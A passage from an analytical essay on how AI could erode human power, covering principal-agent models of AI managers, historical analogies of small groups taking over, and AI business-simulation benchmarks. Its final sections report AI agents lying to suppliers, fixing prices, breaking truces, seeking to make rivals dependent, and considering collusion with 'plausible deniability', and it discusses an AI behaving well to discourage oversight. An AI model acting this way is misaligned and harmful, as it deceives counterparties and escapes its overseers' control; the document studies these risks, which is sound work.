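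Thompson and colleagues expect computing costs to hold back automation in many fields, because a system that can do a job may still cost more than the person doing it. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimates that employing people will remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. A faster fall in costs would shorten that period.

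Societies could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs that stay human by choice "nostalgic", and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even if AI could do every job. Keeping human judges and lawmakers would directly preserve some of people's power, whatever the effect on wages.

### Living on what people own

The income that workers lose in these models goes to whoever owns the computing and other capital. If people owned that capital, they could become richer than ever without working. Restrepo suggests taxing it to pay everyone an income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns.

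Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that owners could be safe even among robots far more capable than they are. The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a passage in which he compares the situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care more about their neighbours respecting property than sharing their values. If the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, people's investments should buy them "a comfortable if not central place".

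The robots would need a reason to keep humans under that law. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs that own property will come to rely on the property system, and that stealing from humans would undermine it. His essay *The case for AI property rights* compares secure property to a convention that people follow because they expect others to. Such a convention does not require the parties to like each other or be equally powerful. For example, if an AI-run court cancelled every human's shares, AI shareholders might worry that theirs could be cancelled too.

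One objection is that a property right is worth only as much as the owner's ability to enforce it, and Mohseni rejects Hanson's argument on the basis of his model. Assadi could answer that other AIs would enforce the law to protect themselves. This is plausible if AIs would see taking property from humans as a threat to their own property. But AIs could adopt a rule that only humans lose their property, which would not threaten any AI.

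Such a rule would be hardest to apply if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies, through the same funds and registers. Barnett's argument about norms implies that the rule would also worry AIs that expected newer models to overtake them. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if AIs vary widely in ability and keep overtaking one another, and weakest if a few similar systems can easily agree on whom to exclude.

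Owners can also lose wealth without theft if a government taxes it or a company issues new shares that dilute theirs. A reader's reply to the essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that owning capital will not save people from disempowerment, partly because states would no longer need people, a concern Kulveit and colleagues share. Thompson and colleagues worry more that human owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power from their wealth and use it to change how income is shared, at the expense of people who own little.

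### Who decides inside the firm

Even owners whose property is perfectly secure might not decide what their companies do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models why someone with the right to decide may lack actual control. An owner (the "principal") hires a manager (the "agent") to help choose among several projects, at least one of which would be very bad for her. The owner has probability E of learning how good each project is, and the manager has probability e.

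If the owner is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the manager is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing without information would be worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The owner always has formal authority, but the manager has real authority when only he is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose an owner who knows her business well has E = 0.6, and her human manager has e = 0.8. The manager decides 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Then suppose an AI replaces the manager, and its plans are so complicated that the owner rarely understands them. If E falls to 0.05 and e rises to 0.95, the AI decides 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time. The owner decides 5% of the time, though her legal rights haven't changed.

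How much this costs her depends on α, the fraction of her best possible profit that she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite project. If her best project is worth B, her expected profit is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of informing herself. With B = 100, and before subtracting that cost, she gets:

| Match between their aims (α) | Human manager (E = 0.6, e = 0.8) | AI manager (E = 0.05, e = 0.95) |
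|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88.8 | 86.2 |
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 |
| 0.1 | 63.2 | 14.0 |

An owner who lets an AI decide loses little if its aims closely match hers, and she may gain overall because she spends less time checking. She loses most of her profit if their aims match poorly.

A better agent also gives the owner less reason to check. In the model, a small increase in E is worth B(1 − eα) per unit. With α = 0.9 and B = 100, this is 55 if the agent is informed half the time, and 14.5 if it is informed 95% of the time. The owner of a capable, mostly loyal AI therefore has good reason to stop looking closely. But if she thinks α is 0.95 when it is 0.5, and the AI is informed 95% of the time, she values checking at less than a fifth of what it is worth. An influence-seeking AI could encourage that mistake by behaving well.

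Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including urgent decisions and a superior with too much to oversee. Both apply to a board whose AI makes thousands of decisions a day. Aghion and Tirole also find that close supervision discourages managers, who put less effort into finding good projects if they expect the owner to overrule them. An AI may not need that freedom to work hard. In that case, its owner could check its work as much as she liked without making it less useful, but she would have difficulty understanding it.

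The model assumes that the agent's favourite project always brings the owner some profit, so she can safely approve it without understanding it. This leaves out the most dangerous case, in which the project is ruinous. An owner who knew that her AI might recommend such a project would refuse to approve what she could not understand, if she could tolerate the delay.

### Does economic theory support the fear?

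Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* uses the economics of delegation to argue directly against Christiano's scenario. Hanson treats the scenario as a claim about agency rents, the extra gains an agent can make because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. He thinks it natural that these rents would grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so AIs would gain more as they did more, but so would the people they worked for. He sees no support in the very large literature on delegation for the idea that people would end up worse off, let alone face a catastrophe.

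Hanson notes that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and still find that rents are modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom, and suspects the child would do better with more capable advisers. He thinks anyone who considers AI radically different from other agents has to show why. Hanson grants that AIs could earn income, save it and eventually control most capital, but he considers this a familiar concern, separate from Christiano's.

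*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports that Christiano said his scenario did not require AIs to earn unusually large rents. Ordinary rents could add up until AIs had more influence over the future than humans did. The worst harm would come later, when AIs used that influence, and models of delegation do not cover what agents do with their gains.

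Carlier and Davidson also doubt that we can learn much about AI from existing models. After searching widely and consulting specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Results in this field often depend on small details of the model, so they may not hold in a new situation. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they leave out the possibility that an AI does something disastrous that nobody foresaw.

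Hanson replied that critics could dismiss any theory for its imperfect assumptions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful anyway. He is right that the literature gives no general reason to expect smarter agents to be worse for their principals. But it includes few studies of principals who are less capable than their agents, so it doesn't offer much reassurance about that case either.

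The size of AI's rents is also uncertain. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to be larger when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and smaller when agents compete, which AIs might do fiercely because they are easy to copy. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked why competition would not eliminate the rents altogether, and Carlier and Davidson revised their claim to say that AIs could, rather than would, earn some rents. An AI whose owner switches it off after each task might also be unable to save anything it earns.

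In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong objects that Hanson's argument relies on institutions that can detect and punish agents who abuse their position. Human agents sometimes betray their principals completely when they can get away with it. Carlier and Davidson expect people to stop using AIs that they cannot hold to an agreement. A commenter doubts that people would notice the problem in time, and Tarn's directors could not have stopped using their agent even if they had noticed.

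Under Aghion and Tirole's model, Hanson and Christiano could both be right. Suppose the young monarch understands 5% of decisions and gets a payoff of 5 when ruling alone. With a regent who is informed 95% of the time and whose aims match the monarch's only halfway (α = 0.5), the monarch gets 50. Hanson is right that the capable regent makes the monarch much better off. But the regent makes 90% of the decisions, and Christiano and Ngo are concerned about this loss of control. The monarch can grow up and learn to govern, but the owner of a rapidly improving AI may understand less of its work each year.

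*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same framework to AI agents that delegate to one another. It calls the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does "agency loss". It argues that economists already have concepts for scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, because they have long studied agents with hidden information and different aims. These concepts could help designers choose what to monitor when one AI delegates to another. The size of the loss is harder to estimate because it depends on the AI's goals and how much its principal can see.

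## Historical comparisons: power before and after people were needed

Some governments already depend on income that most of their citizens do little to produce. In the mid-1990s, fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP in Kuwait and Angola. An oil field needs few workers, and a government that owns one can raise money without taxing many people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have power partly because their rulers need them. If so, countries like these should be less democratic than others.

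### Oil and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this with data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's oil exports, as a share of GDP, with its score five years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, controlling for differences in income, religion and earlier type of government. He estimated that oil lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a state as reliant on it as Kuwait or Nigeria.

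A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy support and pay for more soldiers and police. When Ross added a measure of taxation to his model, oil's estimated effect on democracy shrank by 17%, so low taxes may explain part of that effect. Exports of food and other farm goods were not associated with less democracy. Farming employs many more people than oil does, but it also brings less money directly to the state, so this result cannot show which difference matters.

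In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such curse. They objected that Ross and others had mostly compared different countries with each other. If Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Sweden, the cause may be something that predates its oil production. A weak dictatorship might also pump more oil because it has few other ways to raise money. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and used country fixed effects, a method that considers only changes within each country. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their reliance grew, while 19 seemed to become more democratic. Ross himself had reported in a footnote to his 2001 article that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant with fixed effects.

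Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept a large part of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry. According to one study Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half the rate after 1980. They still became somewhat more democratic, so comparing them only with their own past makes oil look harmless. When the model kept fixed effects but allowed oil's effect to change in the early 1980s, oil had a clear negative effect on democracy.

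Oil production never needed many workers, but it did little visible harm to democracy until rulers received the money. AI's effect on people's power may likewise depend on who collects the income from it, as well as on how much work it replaces.

Oil's effect on democracy is also modest. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among consistent oil producers after 1984. They note that other studies find oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Consistent with the first finding, *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* (2024) estimates that a giant oil or gas discovery more than doubles an autocrat's remaining time in power.

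If oil money protects rulers, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell and protests increased, as the theory predicts, though the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

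Smith and Waldner (2021) still doubt that there is a global oil curse. They think researchers have mistaken the effects of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a general law. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, they add that oil helped determine which states on the Arabian Peninsula survived. The data leave out small monarchies without oil that their neighbours absorbed, so undemocratic states without oil look rarer than they were. Latin America does not fit the pattern either. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning that found dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

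Existing institutions may explain some of these differences. Brazil shares out royalties from offshore oil by a formula that local politicians cannot influence, so researchers can isolate the money's effect on local politics. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) compared about 950 municipalities and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. Those incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. Winning re-election is much less serious than ending democracy, but the study gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between countries do.

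### Why elites extended the vote

In 1831, Lord Grey's government proposed to give more British men the vote. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," he told Parliament. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why a ruling elite might extend the vote even though the new voters would probably tax the elite.

Suppose poor people earn 10 a year, or 15 in a year when the rich share some of their income. A revolution would give the poor 13 a year from then on, but they can stage one only in some years, perhaps when a war has weakened the government. In these dangerous years the rich can offer to share, but everyone knows they will stop once the danger has passed. If one year in five is dangerous, and people value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, the offer is worth a steady 11.4 a year. That is less than 13, so the poor would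 rather revolt. If they get the vote, they can set taxes that give them 15 every year, so they have no reason to revolt, and the rich avoid losing everything.

A more frequent threat makes the rich less likely to extend the vote. If four years in five are dangerous, the rich will have to share most of the time anyway. Their offer is then worth 14.1, so the poor accept it and the rich stay in charge. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

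In this model, people use a brief period of leverage to win a lasting right to vote. That would be encouraging for people whose leverage over AI, or over its owners, is about to shrink, but it depends on Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that the elite cannot take the vote back. They argue that people are hard to exclude once they have formed political parties, and that difficulty is a form of leverage. If AI made those parties easy to ignore or suppress, the vote might not last.

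Riots at home are poor evidence for the theory, because whatever causes a riot may also cause a reform. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, instead used revolutions in neighbouring countries, which would alarm a government but did not start in its own politics. In European data from 1820 to 1938, they found strong evidence that such threats led governments to extend the vote. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. It also notes that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

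Governments that need mass armies may have to offer their soldiers something too. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to wider voting rights. But war can also widen voting rights by bringing down a government that had resisted reform, whether or not that government needed soldiers. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without giving its soldiers any real say in government.

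Some groups gained rights with little leverage of their own. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also mattered, especially for women's suffrage. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 by petitioning and campaigning, with no prospect of an armed revolt. In 1833, Britain limited children's working hours in textile mills, although children could neither vote nor fight. In both cases, people who already had power took up the cause. This is what Mohseni calls care, but it protects people only while someone who cares about them has power.

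### Small groups that took over large societies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests to argue that an AI could take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important Indian Ocean ports for Portugal at around the same time. Kokotajlo thinks better technology and strategy explain much of their success.

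In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors fought on Cortés's side, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his force. Many of these allies came from cities such as Tlaxcala, which had been considering rebellion before he arrived. Historians such as Matthew Restall emphasise how much of the conquest the allies carried out. The Spanish later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region, an example of the commitment problem that a rising power creates.

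Disease is the other main objection. Smallpox killed people on every side and left the Aztec command in disarray. Kokotajlo replied that disease cannot be the main explanation for European success, because it did not help the Portuguese in Asia. His critics answered that Afonso mostly took trading ports, which is much less than conquering a civilisation. The Asian case therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a small group can seize the places on which a large trade depends. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, acknowledged that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

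The English East India Company is a closer comparison for AI in institutions, because it gained much of its power through existing offices and grants. It began as a trading company in 1600 and came to govern Bengal, one of the richest regions of India.

| Year | What the Company gained | How it gained it |
|---|---|---|
| 1717 | Duty-free trade in Bengal | The Mughal emperor granted it for a small annual payment |
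| 1757 | A ruler of Bengal who depended on the Company | It defeated his predecessor after secretly winning over the predecessor's general |
| 1765 | The right to collect Bengal's taxes | The emperor granted it after losing a battle to the Company |
| 1772 | Direct administration of Bengal | Company officials took over from Indian deputies |

The emperor gave the Company its trading privileges, but the Company took control of Bengal's ruler by conspiracy and force. The emperor then legally granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, though he was in no position to refuse. Those taxes helped pay for an army of mostly Indian soldiers, which conquered more territory. The Company kept issuing coins in the emperor's name until 1835. Like Tarn's directors, the emperor had kept formal authority long after losing real authority.

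The East India Company took power in India when the Mughal Empire was already breaking up, and Indian bankers and soldiers supported it for reasons of their own. The British Parliament regulated the Company more and more closely from 1773, and the Crown took over its government of India in 1858. The British state was strong enough to restrain the Company, but doing so did not give power back to Indians.

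### Horses after the engine

People who expect AI to replace human workers often compare those workers to horses. Steam power at first increased the demand for horses, because they pulled the carts that carried goods to and from railway stations. Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution began. By 1924, motor vehicles had helped reduce it to less than two million. Clark points out that horses could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

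The comparison with horses shows that a long period in which machines make workers more useful can end quickly. It is a poor guide to how people might lose power, because horses never had any. Farms and armies depended on horses for centuries, but horses owned nothing and could not vote, organise, or bargain over their work. Being needed gives leverage only to those who can choose to withhold what others need. People can withhold their work, and they can also save money and pass laws while that work is still valuable.

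### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AGI to oil. It argues that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits or can threaten those in power. AGI would be expensive to develop, a few companies and states would control it, and it would produce income without most people's work. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to pay for schools. The paper suggests tracking where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of OECD countries' revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

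They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, and their rulers have to prepare for the day the oil runs out. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and it would not run out. The study of declining oil production gives this argument some support, because people in those countries gained power when oil revenue fell.

Oil wealth does not always leave people poor. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, and both have had autocrats who ruled for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and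 Laine doubt that revolt would remain a credible threat to a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions, such as those Norway had before it found oil, and in an economy that keeps human work at its centre.

The evidence from oil suggests that resource income helps dictators stay in power, but gives little reason to think that it destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine's warning to rich democracies therefore depends mainly on how AI would differ from oil. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also considers a future in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk (an unlikely but very harmful outcome).

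One commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* rejects the usual account of the resource curse. Another argues that an AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape human control, so unemployment would be a minor concern. A further objection is that AGI, unlike oil, might act on its own goals. The reply was that the argument concerns the incentives AGI creates for powerful people and does not require AGI to behave like a resource. That is a reasonable defence, but it limits the argument to AI that someone still controls.

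### What analogies can establish

The East India Company shows that a business can come to govern a large population. It cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because people remember the companies and conquerors that won. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survivors of the expedition reached Mexico. Any estimate of a small group's chances has to include failures like his.

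The oil studies avoid much of this problem by including countries that had no oil. But AI could take a society far outside the range of their data. Even Kuwait needed people to run its ministries, guard its borders and maintain its wells. The 1.5 points that Ross attributed to heavy reliance on oil therefore cannot be scaled up to predict what would happen in a state that needed nobody.

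## Experiments with AI agents running simulated companies

No past society had companies that could run without people, but researchers can simulate one and put an AI agent in charge. The agent starts with some money and a set of tools, runs the company for months of simulated time, and is scored on how much money it has at the end. These tests bear on premise 1 because they show whether an AI can run a company for a year. They also show how agents treat suppliers, rivals and customers when nobody intervenes.

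### Running a software start-up

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an AI agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's goal is to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days. The run ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also search the company's records and write programs to analyse them.

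The simulator hides much of what the agent needs to know. It has 26 groups of customers with different budgets and standards, which the agent has to infer from who subscribes, complains and cancels. Advertising costs money immediately but may take weeks to bring in subscription revenue. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. Each week, the test also erases the agent's record of its own actions, except for a memory file that the agent writes.

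Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models ever finished with more than they started with: two of Anthropic's Claude models and one of OpenAI's GPT models.

| | Best final cash | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |

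The program that beat all the agents uses no AI model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The comparison favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of it in the simulator and reported the best, whereas an agent had to learn about the market while its money ran down. Still, the result shows that a steady policy would have worked better than anything the agents came up with. By a loose estimate, a perfect manager could have made $2.2 billion.

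The high scores also overstate how well the agents did, because the score counts only cash and an agent loses nothing by ending with no business. GPT-5.6 Sol won customers quickly but let the number fall to zero by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers partway through. A real owner would have been left with $11 million and a company with no customers. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week.

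Fable 5 made $11 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two, both times around day 190. Three runs are too few to estimate how often it would go bankrupt. All three also used the same random seed, so they show how much an agent's results vary within one simulated market, but little about how it would do in another. Still, a board would be unlikely to give sole control to a manager with this record.

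The software around the model may explain some of the weakness. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through their developers' own programming tools (Claude Code and Codex, respectively), both took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. In another variant, the agents had only 50 days, and none finished with more than $1 million. That is weaker evidence of incompetence, since a start-up with no customers may well lose money in its first 50 days even under a good manager.

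*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) focuses on whether an agent can learn whom to trust. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and a fixed staff, and chooses which contracts to accept. About a third of the clients expand a job after the agent accepts it, until the staff can hardly finish it in time, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. These clients pay well, so the agent can identify them only by noticing that their jobs keep failing. It sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes, so unless it writes down a bad client's name, it will soon be working for that client again.

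Five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each averaged more than $1 million. The successful agents stuck with one or two good clients, because completing jobs for a client builds trust, which can halve the work later jobs require. In two-thirds of all runs, the agent never recorded a client to avoid in its notes. Failure to spot such clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Much of this looks like bad record-keeping, which developers can probably fix more easily than bad judgement.

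Both tests used models that have since been replaced, so the results don't show how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 would do. But a simpler test has a longer series of scores.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, February 2025) reported that the best models could usually run a simulated vending machine at a profit, but that every model had some runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. Petersson also wanted to test whether models could acquire capital, because an AI would need to do so in many of the scenarios in which it becomes dangerous.

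Petersson's company, Andon Labs, now uses a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent searches for suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and moves stock into the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

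Claude Opus 4.6 ended the year with $8,018 on average, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484 by November 2026. Newer models do not always earn more. Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, partly because its orders were too small for wholesale prices and it haggled badly.

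Epoch AI, a research group, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best AI result. The estimate is based on what the simulation allows, not on a person's actual result. The best AI score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, AI would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though few things in AI have improved at a constant rate for that long.

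An agent can win the job well before then because it costs so little. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 on average and cost $104 a year to run. If that money were real, the owner would keep about $14,300. A person who made $63,000 would be the better choice only if they cost less than about $48,700. The owner of 500 machines could also run 500 copies of the agent, although somebody would still have to fill the machines. Ngo writes that humans will be "less competitive", and how competitive they are depends on the cost of their work as well as its quality.

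Simulated profits may not carry over to real trade. Andon Labs also runs real shops and cafés with AI, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test with real money in which Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon started 15 businesses, all of which lost money over 77 hours.

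### Price-fixing and broken truces

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. Many have tried to fix prices, which means agreeing with rivals not to undercut each other. This is illegal in the United States under the Sherman Act.

In July 2026, Andon Labs matched Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a price agreement between them. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation and matched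 the new price, but said it would not report the matter. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

In such a market, an agent can greatly increase its profit by undercutting the others by one cent. Suppose tourists buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. At the agreed price of $2.15, each agent sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60. When the others match that price the next day, each agent makes $19.20, which is 30 cents less than at the agreed price. The temptation is the same as in Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, except that here the AI agents lose and the customers benefit.

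TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. The record $11,182 that TechRepublic attributes to this competition is Opus 5's average from running a vending machine without rivals.

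Agents that betray each other this readily would have trouble acting together against people, which fits Ngo's remark that AIs trained to compete may undermine themselves as a group. But the agents in these experiments were different models with separate scores, and copies of one model with a shared goal would have much less reason to cheat each other.

Earlier Claude models also fixed prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 checking whether collusion was against the rules, agreeing to it and raising the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It colluded less often than its predecessors. The next model, Fable 5, started every cartel in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels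 in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is weak evidence at best. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude.

Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect. It could equally have refused because insurance fraud is more clearly a crime, while an email about prices looks like ordinary business until someone agrees to it.

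### False claims and dependent customers

Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. By that standard, most recent Claude models lie to suppliers.

In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. Other developers' models do similar things. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should keep quiet about duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to take off sale.

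| Claude model | Average balance, playing alone | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Below $7,400 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Below $7,400 | Yes, and often the instigator | Yes |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six Arena games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None; rejected it about 30 times | Yes |

Some agents have also tried to gain power over their rivals. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, all used tactics such as controlling supplies to dictate a rival's prices. Fable 5 planned to turn one competitor into a wholesale customer, and described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

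This plan is a small-scale version of the AI-run delivery firm that half the wholesalers in a country cannot replace. In Ngo's terms, it is influence-seeking that serves another goal, since control over the rival would have helped Fable 5 make money. Human managers negotiate exclusive supply deals for the same reason. Nothing about the plan suggests that the model sought control for its own sake or pursued anything meant to last beyond the simulated year. But the plan does show that a model can identify dependence as a source of power without anyone suggesting it, which is one of the abilities that Christiano's scenario requires.

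Misconduct does not explain which models earn the most. GPT-6 Astra never lied in Andon Labs' tests and made more money than any Claude model. Across six Arena games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still finished ahead of Opus 5, which paid $8.54. Opus 4.8 did poorly more because it fell for scams than because it was honest. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty.

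But between two equally capable agents, the dishonest one would have an advantage. Opus 5.5 saved 35 cents on every can with its invented quote, and the supplier never found out. If owners choose agents by profit and rarely check how the agents made it, they will tend to choose agents that lie well. As with Mohseni's selfish variants, only a large enough expected penalty would stop this.

### How far the conduct would carry over

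The prompt strongly pushes the agent toward profit by making it the primary goal and stating that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". A firm could give its agent different instructions. TechRepublic cites another test in which AI systems managed other AI systems. A clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested. Similar instructions might reduce lying and price-fixing, though a rule is harder to follow when following it costs money.

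Agents in the Arena also learn that misbehavior goes unpunished. Whenever one complains to management, it receives an automatic reply that someone "may or may not" act on the report, and nobody ever does. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. Outside the simulation, suppliers share information, customers go elsewhere, and competition authorities impose fines. The test is therefore a poor model of a well-supervised company, but a better one of Tarn in its later years, when the directors learned about the market mainly from the agent's own reports.

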